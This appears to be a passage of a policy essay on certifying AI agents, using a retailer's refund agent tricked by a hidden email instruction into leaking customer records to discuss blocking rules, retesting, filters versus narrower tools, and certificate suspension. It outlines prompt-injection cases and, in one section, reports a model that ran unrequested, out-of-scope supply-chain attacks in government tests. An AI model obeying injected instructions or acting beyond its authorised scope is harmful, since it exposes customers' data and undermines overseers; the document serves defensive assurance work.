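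Whether a successful injection is a critical finding depends on what the agent can do afterwards, which the retailer controls. Once the retailer restricts the lookup tool to the recipient's own records, about 2% of the hostile emails may still trick the model, but the tool will not open anyone else's record. The same emails may still trigger refunds, but these are not critical either if the retailer caps their total at a sum it can absorb.

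The testers have to attack the restriction before anyone relies on it. If a retailer narrowed the tool but still let it treat any address in a customer's notes as the customer's own, the retailer would still have a critical finding.

Narrower permissions don't help when the agent's purpose requires the dangerous combination. Suppose the retailer's finance director wants an assistant that reads her incoming mail, searches her old messages and replies by itself. A stranger's email could make it search for salary data and send him the result. Without the ability to search or reply, the assistant would be much less useful. If she has to approve every reply, she saves less time and is protected only as long as she reads what she approves. The rule blocks the version that replies without approval, possibly for years.

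If a company knew that a particular email made a clerk send out customer records, it would take away his access until it had solved the problem. So although supporters of such assistants can fairly point out that criminals also deceive employees by email and companies don't ban employees, the comparison supports blocking deployment while a critical finding is open. A criminal can also send an agent a thousand emails much faster than he can deceive a clerk a thousand times.

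### What a delay costs

Blocking a release can also do harm. The Financial Stability Board notes that a financial firm that does not adopt AI may be less able to detect fraud. Its final report, published on 15 October 2026, lists "reduced competitiveness and diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats" among the risks of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If the refund agent is not deployed, customers will wait longer for their money and the retailer will pay more employees to answer email.

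How much harm a delay does depends on what the company does in the meantime. The consultation report describes a large international bank that was developing a machine-learning model for its trading business. The bank expected it to outperform the existing model, which did not use AI. In tests, the new model did not do so consistently, and its stability was among the weak points. The training data did not represent the data the model would receive in use, and other aspects did not fully match deployment conditions. The new model was also more complex and therefore harder to assess. The bank postponed the deployment and kept the old model.

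This case involved neither an agent nor an attack, and the bank weighed several weaknesses together instead of applying a blocking rule. But it shows why postponing deployment can cause little disruption, since the bank already had a working model. Similarly, the retailer's employees can continue to issue refunds as they did before. The delay may also be short. Restricting a lookup tool might take a few days, while making the model more resistant could take months and might not succeed.

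AIUC asked the Board to add a case in which a company restricted, delayed or rejected a deployment because the evidence or controls were insufficient, but did not submit one itself. Companies rarely publish such decisions, so there is little evidence on how much blocked releases cost or how much harm they prevent.

The decision is harder when an unsafe version is already in use. Suppose the live refund agent has two critical weaknesses, and a new version repairs one of them. Blocking the new version would leave customers with the worse one. To apply the rule consistently, the retailer also has to withdraw approval from the live version and have employees handle refunds until the second repair works. If employees can't take over, the retailer should install the new version, because it is safer, but record it as restricted.

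### Restricted and conditional release

Instead of giving the agent approved status, a company can release it for fewer uses, or on conditions that prevent the attack from doing harm. The Board's consultation report mentions closer human oversight and limiting a system to lower-risk areas until concerns ease, and notes that such measures are often temporary.

| Status | What the retailer could do while the hidden instruction still works | What could go wrong |
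|---|---|---|
| Conditionally approved | Have an employee approve every reply that contains customer data | She approves replies without reading them |
| Restricted | Remove the lookup tool and let the agent answer only general questions | Employees still have to do most of the work |
| Suspended | Switch off the live agent until the repair works | Customers wait, and the retailer comes under pressure to restart too early |

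A condition has to take effect before the release. If the retailer promises to repair the lookup tool by January, a stranger can still steal records in November. A deadline is acceptable for lesser findings, such as wrong delivery dates, where the retailer can correct the damage afterwards.

The condition also has to fit the harm. For agents that handle customers' money, the consultation report suggests human approval above a certain value. The refund agent already has such a limit, but it doesn't cover the stolen record because sending an email moves no money. The Board asks firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A suitable trigger for the refund agent would be any reply that contains an address or order history. The email system should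 enforce it, since a model that has just followed a stranger's instruction can't be trusted to ask for approval.

Human approval is the weakest of these measures. The consultation report recommends investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. If the employee also misses planted replies that contain the wrong customer's data, the condition has failed and the retailer should withdraw the conditional approval.

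### Who may accept the risk

A certifier sees the refund agent for a few weeks. It doesn't know what slow refunds cost the retailer, and it gains nothing if the agent works well. One can therefore argue, as AIUC does, that the retailer should decide.

The objection is right about the retailer's own money. If testers show that a stranger can get 480 dollars and the retailer can afford the fraud, the retailer may release the agent and cover the losses. It has a much weaker claim to accept the risk of a leaked address, because the harm falls on a customer who wasn't asked. The certifier must also decide for itself, because certification is a public statement that others rely on, and the retailer's willingness to take a risk doesn't make that statement true.

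The two decisions can therefore come apart. The certifier withholds the certificate while the critical finding is open. The retailer may in exceptional cases still run the agent, but without the certificate and never with approved status. Someone outside the product team, such as the chief risk officer, should sign a written acceptance of the risk. It should state:

- what an attacker can do and whom he can harm;
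- why the retailer can't release the agent with narrower permissions;
- which other controls are in place, and who tested them;
- the date on which the exception ends.

AIUC also lists exceptions and their expiry dates among the evidence a company might keep for a high-risk system. The expiry date matters most because, without one, nobody has to justify the exception again.

The chief risk officer should refuse to sign in the case of the hidden instruction, since restricting the lookup tool is easy and removes the danger. An exception is easier to defend when a delay would itself endanger people. Suppose the agent also answers urgent questions about recalled chargers at night, when no employee is on duty, and needs the order history to tell which charger a customer bought. Switching the agent off might lead to a fire. Even then, the retailer should first consider a recorded message telling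 everyone who calls or writes to unplug the charger.

One problem with written acceptance is that the chief risk officer, although outside the product team, works for the same company and reports to the same board. If she signs every request, critical findings will never block deployment. The retailer should report each exception to the certifier and the insurer, and its internal auditors should count how many it has renewed. Customers still have no say in these decisions. If the harm could be severe, the retailer would have to tell them about the weakness before they use the agent, and most companies would rather repair it than disclose it.

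### Downgrading, and not looking

A blocking rule gives the retailer more incentive to argue that a critical finding should be rated high instead. Averaging the findings' grades would reduce that incentive, since lowering one grade slightly would change the result only slightly.

The plain definition of a critical finding makes some disputes easier to settle, but the owner decides how large a loss it can absorb and could raise that limit to avoid a critical grade. A retailer that had set the limit at 10,000 dollars could raise it to 100,000 after the testers found a way to steal 50,000. The certifier should record the limit before testing begins. It should also have the testers settle the grade before they discuss the release date with the retailer, and keep the people who grade findings separate from those who decide on the certificate. Restricted status also helps, because the retailer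 has less to gain from a lower grade if a critical finding doesn't mean losing the agent altogether.

A company can evade the rule more quietly by testing less. An agent has no open critical findings if nobody has looked for any, so the rule favours a retailer that hired one tester for two days over one that hired three for two weeks. Common Criteria limits this problem by prescribing the work evaluators must complete before an evaluation can pass. A certifier of agents needs similar minimums for each risk tier, such as the hours of human testing, the number of automated attempts and the system layers testers must attack. The certifier can also plant weaknesses to check whether the testers were paying attention. These measures make shallow testing harder, but testers who want to please a client can still fill the required hours with attacks they expect to fail.

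### OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest a large developer has recently come to blocking a release over a finding of this kind. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case doesn't show that it followed a fixed rule. Managers could have reached the same decision by weighing risks and benefits, and might decide differently next time.

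Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra under limits that resemble restricted status. It classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. That level describes what a model can do, whereas a critical finding is a documented failure. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

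On 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, the UK's AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were out of scope. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

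Because the filters were off, these results are not an open finding against the public version, but they still matter to anyone who builds an agent on it. A filter that refuses users' requests for cyberattacks may not stop an attack the model starts itself. Before approving such an agent, a certifier should repeat the runs with the filters on and with the agent's real tools. OpenAI may have known the results before the release, but customers who adopted the model in those 25 days had to decide without them.

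Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows how easily a company can remove its own blocking rule. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge covered model development, not the release of a product with a known flaw, but a deployment rule would face the same competitive pressure.

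There is a serious argument for such a condition. If a careful developer pauses and its competitors don't, the most capable models may come from less careful companies, and everyone may be worse off. The argument is much weaker for the retailer. If it delays its refund agent until January, it may lose some customers to a competitor, but the delay doesn't make that competitor's agent more dangerous.

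The retailer can make its rule harder to abandon by writing it into the contract with the certifier before testing starts. The certifier would then have to withhold the certificate even if the retailer's board decided in November to release the agent anyway. Certifiers compete for customers too, so they should publish the rule and report how often they grant exceptions.

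## Closing a finding and keeping the certificate valid

A blocking rule is only as strict as its definition of "closed". If the retailer could close the hidden-instruction finding by resending the email once and getting a harmless reply, an unrepaired agent would pass 98 times out of 100.

### From the report to the repair

Suppose an older version of the refund agent already answers some customers and uses the same lookup tool. The retailer should contain the problem without waiting to understand the cause. It should switch off the lookup tool in the live version, have employees answer questions that need a customer record, and save the logs.

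It then has to find out whether anyone has already used the attack. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), a self-assessment form for businesses that accept payment cards, lists what a company must do after an important security control fails: restore the control, record when the failure began and ended, document the cause, deal with any security problems that arose in the meantime, and prevent a recurrence. For the refund agent, the starting date matters most. If the lookup tool has opened every record since March, the retailer has to search all outgoing mail since March for other customers' data.

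The hidden instruction worked for three reasons: the model obeyed a stranger's text, the lookup tool opened any record, and the reply went to whoever had written in. Fixing any one of these could stop the attack, but a retailer that decides "the model was tricked" will probably look only for a better model. The retailer should also check its other tools. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) warns that a flaw in one place may reflect a working practice that has produced the same flaw elsewhere. For example, a parcel-tracking tool built by the same engineers might also accept any customer's number.

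Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should retest it, because he will tend to try the emails he had in mind when he wrote it. The retest has three parts:

- **The original attack.** The tester resends it often enough to distinguish a repair from luck. At a 2% success rate, that takes about 150 emails.
- **Variants.** She pursues the same goal with other wordings, other languages, attachments, delivery notes and case notes. She should also try the instruction in ordinary black text, since the agent never sees the colour.
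- **A regression test.** Software resends every attack that has ever worked and a set of ordinary requests. An agent that refuses to look up anybody's order would resist the attack but be useless.

Before the retest, the testers should remove whatever they left behind. The PCI Security Standards Council asks them to disclose any accounts they created and tools they installed. After testing an agent, they also have to delete false case notes, which could distort the retest or help the next attacker. If they worked on a test copy, the retailer must make the same repair in the live system, and the testers must check it there.

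The last step is to record the decision. The Council's outline for a retest report includes the dates of both tests, the original findings and the new results. For an agent, the record should also include the exact version, the variants, the number of attempts and the name of the person who declared the finding closed.

### The duty to retest in PCI DSS

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) already requires retesting. Under requirement 11.4, a company that handles card data must run penetration tests from inside and outside its network at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change. It must correct exploitable weaknesses according to its own assessment of their risk, then repeat the test to verify the corrections. A promise to repair is not enough, because an assessor examines the test results. The company must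 keep the records for at least 12 months.

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS was still in use in July 2026, when the Council published a mapping of it to an American security framework (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*). The Council had just asked for comments on the standard, so its wording may change.

The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent, which the PCI Security Standards Council defines as separate from the management of the target systems. An outside firm that helped install, maintain or support a system may not test it either. Under these rules, the head of customer service could not have her own engineers retest the refund agent, and a security firm that supports the lookup tool could not retest it.

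The rule doesn't require a new tester. According to Schellman, the firm that ran the original test usually does the retest. This is efficient because the firm knows the attack, but its testers may think of the same variants as before. For a critical finding, it makes sense for the tester who found the problem to repeat the original attack, and for a colleague who has never seen that attack to invent the variants.

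PCI DSS's retesting rules are too weak for an agent in two respects. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* explains that the retest only has to confirm that the weaknesses from the original test were repaired. If the testers discover new ones during the retest, requirement 11.4 doesn't oblige the company to repair them. This may be enough for a server with a missing update, because the update is either installed or not, but an agent that resists the email used in the original test may still obey a reworded one.

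The company also sets its own deadlines. In Schellman's example, a policy allows six months to close low-risk findings, and the assessor checks whether the company met that deadline. Six months is acceptable for an error such as a wrong delivery date, but a critical finding needs immediate containment, however long the repair takes.

### A filter or a narrower tool

The retailer considers two repairs. One is a filter, a second model that reads every incoming email and holds back any that contains instructions for the agent. A tester who did not build the filter sends 300 hostile emails and obtains no records.

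The filter clearly helps. If it did nothing and each email still worked 2% of the time, the chance of all 300 failing would be only about 0.2%. But by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would give an attacker up to a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. This limit applies only to emails like those in the retest. An attacker who works out what the filter blocks will write something else, as Nasr and colleagues did against other defences.

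The other repair removes the agent's ability to send a record to an address the customer has not verified. The lookup tool compares the reply's destination address with the verified address in the record, and returns nothing if they differ. The hidden instruction may still trick the model, but the model cannot pass on a record it has not received, however the instruction is worded.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws the same distinction. It lists several ways to detect hostile prompts, then describes preventing harmful outcomes by design as more robust. Its example is CaMeL, a system in which separate software enforces rules about where data may go, even after an injection has fooled the model. The paper reports no experiment comparing the approaches, so the case for the narrower tool rests mainly on how it works.

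The narrower tool also needs a test. PCI DSS has a closely similar requirement for segmentation, which means isolating the systems that hold card data from the rest of a network. A company that relies on segmentation must test it at least once a year and after every change to it, and confirm that it is "operational and effective".

For the lookup tool, the testers can leave out the model and send requests directly to the tool, as if an attacker already controlled everything the model does. The tool follows a fixed rule, so repeating the same request hundreds of times would teach them little. They need many different requests, such as these:

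- A stranger opens his own customer account and verifies his address. The tool has to check that the address belongs to the customer in the record, because checking only that someone has verified it would let him in.
- The agent looks up a record for its rightful owner, then adds a stranger as a second recipient of the reply.
- The agent changes the verified address through another tool before it looks up the record.
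- The agent gets the same home address from the parcel-tracking tool, which nobody has restricted.

If any of these works, the path is still open, and the retailer has to extend the restriction and test it again.

With the narrower lookup tool, a customer who writes from a new address must confirm it before the agent can discuss her order, and some customers will telephone instead. The filter will hold back some genuine complaints. The retailer might still install both, because the filter would reduce unauthorised refunds and the narrower lookup tool does nothing about them.

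### What counts as closed

For ordinary penetration tests, the PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to keep protective systems, such as web application firewalls, from interfering, so that the test shows whether the service behind them is safe if they fail or an attacker gets round them. The same check shows how the two repairs differ. With the filter switched off, the hidden instruction gets a customer's record in about one email in fifty, but with the narrower tool it gets none, whether the filter is on or off.

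A critical finding should therefore count as closed only if a control outside the model prevents the harm whatever the model does. Someone who did not build that control must also have tried and failed to get round it, on the version that the retailer will release. If only a filter stops a stranger from reaching the customer records, the agent is safer than before, but the finding remains open and the certificate should not be valid.

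An employee's approval doesn't close a finding, but it can be a condition for a limited release while engineers build a better control.

Testing can provide enough evidence to close a finding rated below critical, but not a critical one. If thousands of hostile emails fail against the filter, an attacker who sends 100 similar ones will probably fail too. For a finding below critical, the retailer can decide in advance what rate of unauthorised refunds it will accept under a daily cap, then measure whether the filter keeps to that rate. For a critical finding, this evidence is too weak because the attacker can choose emails unlike those tested, and the harm is permanent.

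Under this definition, some findings will stay open for a long time. The finance director's email assistant, for example, should stay restricted until someone invents a control that prevents the leak but still lets the assistant do its job.

If every attack in a retest fails, the testing may have been inadequate. PCI DSS warns that a penetration test without findings is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". A retest differs because an effective repair should make the attacks fail, but the certifier should still read the list of attempts before accepting the result.

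### Changes that reopen the assessment

A finding can recur after the retailer closes it. An engineer might replace the lookup tool and forget to include the address check, and nobody would notice the omission from the agent's replies.

PCI DSS requires new tests after a "significant" change but leaves each company to decide what is significant. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests considering whether the change could affect the network's security or allow access to card data. A retailer in a hurry can answer no. AIUC therefore wants the Financial Stability Board to define material change and proposes a long list of examples. Applied to the refund agent, the main ones look like this:

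| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the dated version | All saved attacks, new variants and ordinary tasks |
| Prompt | The agent should be more generous about late parcels | Attacks that aim at refunds, and ordinary tasks |
| Tools | The agent can change delivery addresses | The risk tier, then a new human test of the tool |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises to 5,000 dollars | The largest possible loss, and human approval |
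| Memory | Members of a household share case notes | Leaks and false notes that pass between customers |
| Use | The agent also answers the retailer's suppliers | The threat model, then whatever it adds |
| Threats | Criminals start to use a new kind of injection | That injection, on the current version |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the company can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. This is hard to show for a model or a prompt, because one new sentence can alter the agent's behaviour anywhere. It is much easier for the lookup tool, which is separate code. A new model doesn't change the address check, so the testers only need to confirm that the agent still uses the same tool. But the filter's 300 results came from testing it with the old model, so a new model would make them out of date. The narrower tool is therefore also cheaper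 to keep certified than the filter.

If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, AIUC wants the company to reconsider the deployment decision before expanding the agent's use. The retailer should test the 5,000-dollar limit before it lets the agent make payments that large.

The list could become a burden, because a retailer that edits its prompt every week can't hire human testers 52 times a year. Software could resend the saved attacks after every edit, while people test changes to tools, permissions, memory and use. Each new version should be compared with the one the certifier assessed, because twenty small edits can each look harmless next to the previous week's prompt but together produce a different agent.

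The retailer cannot see some changes because its model supplier makes them. PCI DSS addresses a similar problem by requiring hosting companies that serve many customers to either give each customer evidence of adequate penetration tests or let the customer run its own. The retailer should negotiate the same terms with its model supplier, along with advance notice of changes. AIUC counts such notices among the evidence worth keeping.

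### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

An agent that never changes can still become less safe as attackers improve. Tomašev and colleagues propose recertifying agents periodically as tests get better. An expiry date, such as AIUC-1's 12-month limit, forces this. AIUC also suggests that a system's assurance record identify the version of the assessment criteria, so a buyer can tell whether an agent passed this year's tests or an easier set from the year before.

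Suspension makes a certificate invalid for a time, and withdrawal ends it. The retailer can suspend or retire its own agent, but buyers and insurers rely on the certificate, so the certifier needs separate powers over it. Under a strict blocking rule, the certifier would suspend the certificate when:

- testers confirm a critical finding within the operating envelope;
- the retailer misses a scheduled test;
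- the retailer expands the agent's use or permissions without a reassessment.

The certificate would become valid again only after an independent retest. The certifier would withdraw it if the retailer missed the repair deadline, concealed a finding or obstructed the testers.

A retailer that expects the certifier to withdraw its certificate may prefer to let it expire quietly. The certifier's public registry should therefore show whether a critical finding was open on the day a certificate ended.

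When a certifier publishes a suspension, attackers also learn that the agent has a serious weakness. The certifier can limit this risk by giving the retailer a few hours to switch off the lookup tool, then publishing the suspension without describing the attack. Companies that run their own copies of the agent need a private warning at once, because the retailer can't switch off their tools for them.

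### The Cloud Security Alliance's draft and the case for a halt

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance drafted a certification scheme for agentic systems. It has tiers, a multi-phase audit and monitoring after certification, and it allows 30 to 90 days to resolve an alert. The draft is not binding, so a buyer whose supplier cites the scheme should ask whether the Alliance has adopted it and whether the final version keeps this time limit.

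A scheme that keeps an agent's registry entry live throughout the window is incompatible with a strict blocking rule. Suppose the alert concerns the hidden instruction and an attacker sends 100 emails a day. At a 2% success rate, the attacker can expect to obtain about 60 customer records in 30 days and 180 in 90 days. A buyer who checks the registry during that time would see a valid certificate.

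The certifier should not suspend a certificate at every alert, because many alerts are false alarms, and a competitor could trigger some deliberately by sending hostile emails. A suspension may also breach the retailer's contracts or affect its insurance. The certifier should investigate quickly, and could allow two or three days to establish whether an alert reflects a critical finding. If it does, the registry entry should change to "suspended" immediately, and the retailer would have the 30-to-90-day window to make the repair before it loses the certificate. For lesser findings, the entry could stay live for the whole window.

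Tomašev and colleagues start from the opposite default. They consider large networks of agents that trade and delegate tasks among themselves, where one agent's failure can spread. When red teamers find a vulnerability in such a network, its operators should be able to fix the problem immediately and, if necessary, halt the agents' interactions until the update is in place. The agents would then go through certification again "if appropriate".

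The proposal fits the blocking rule much better than a live registry entry does, but the paper doesn't define when a halt is necessary or who decides that recertification is appropriate. Elsewhere it describes automatic halts that end once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. That would be too early for a critical finding, because nobody would yet have retested a repair. The paper acknowledges that many of its measures still need to be developed in practice.

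Halting the refund agent is simple because it works alone and employees can take over. In a network, the operators also have to stop tasks that the agent has already delegated, so Tomašev and colleagues want systems that track those tasks. Recertification is harder too. If thousands of agents share a flawed component, people can't retest every agent by hand. The vendor could repair the component and have software resend the attack to all of the agents, while human testers focus on those with the most dangerous permissions. Any agent not yet retested would stay suspended.
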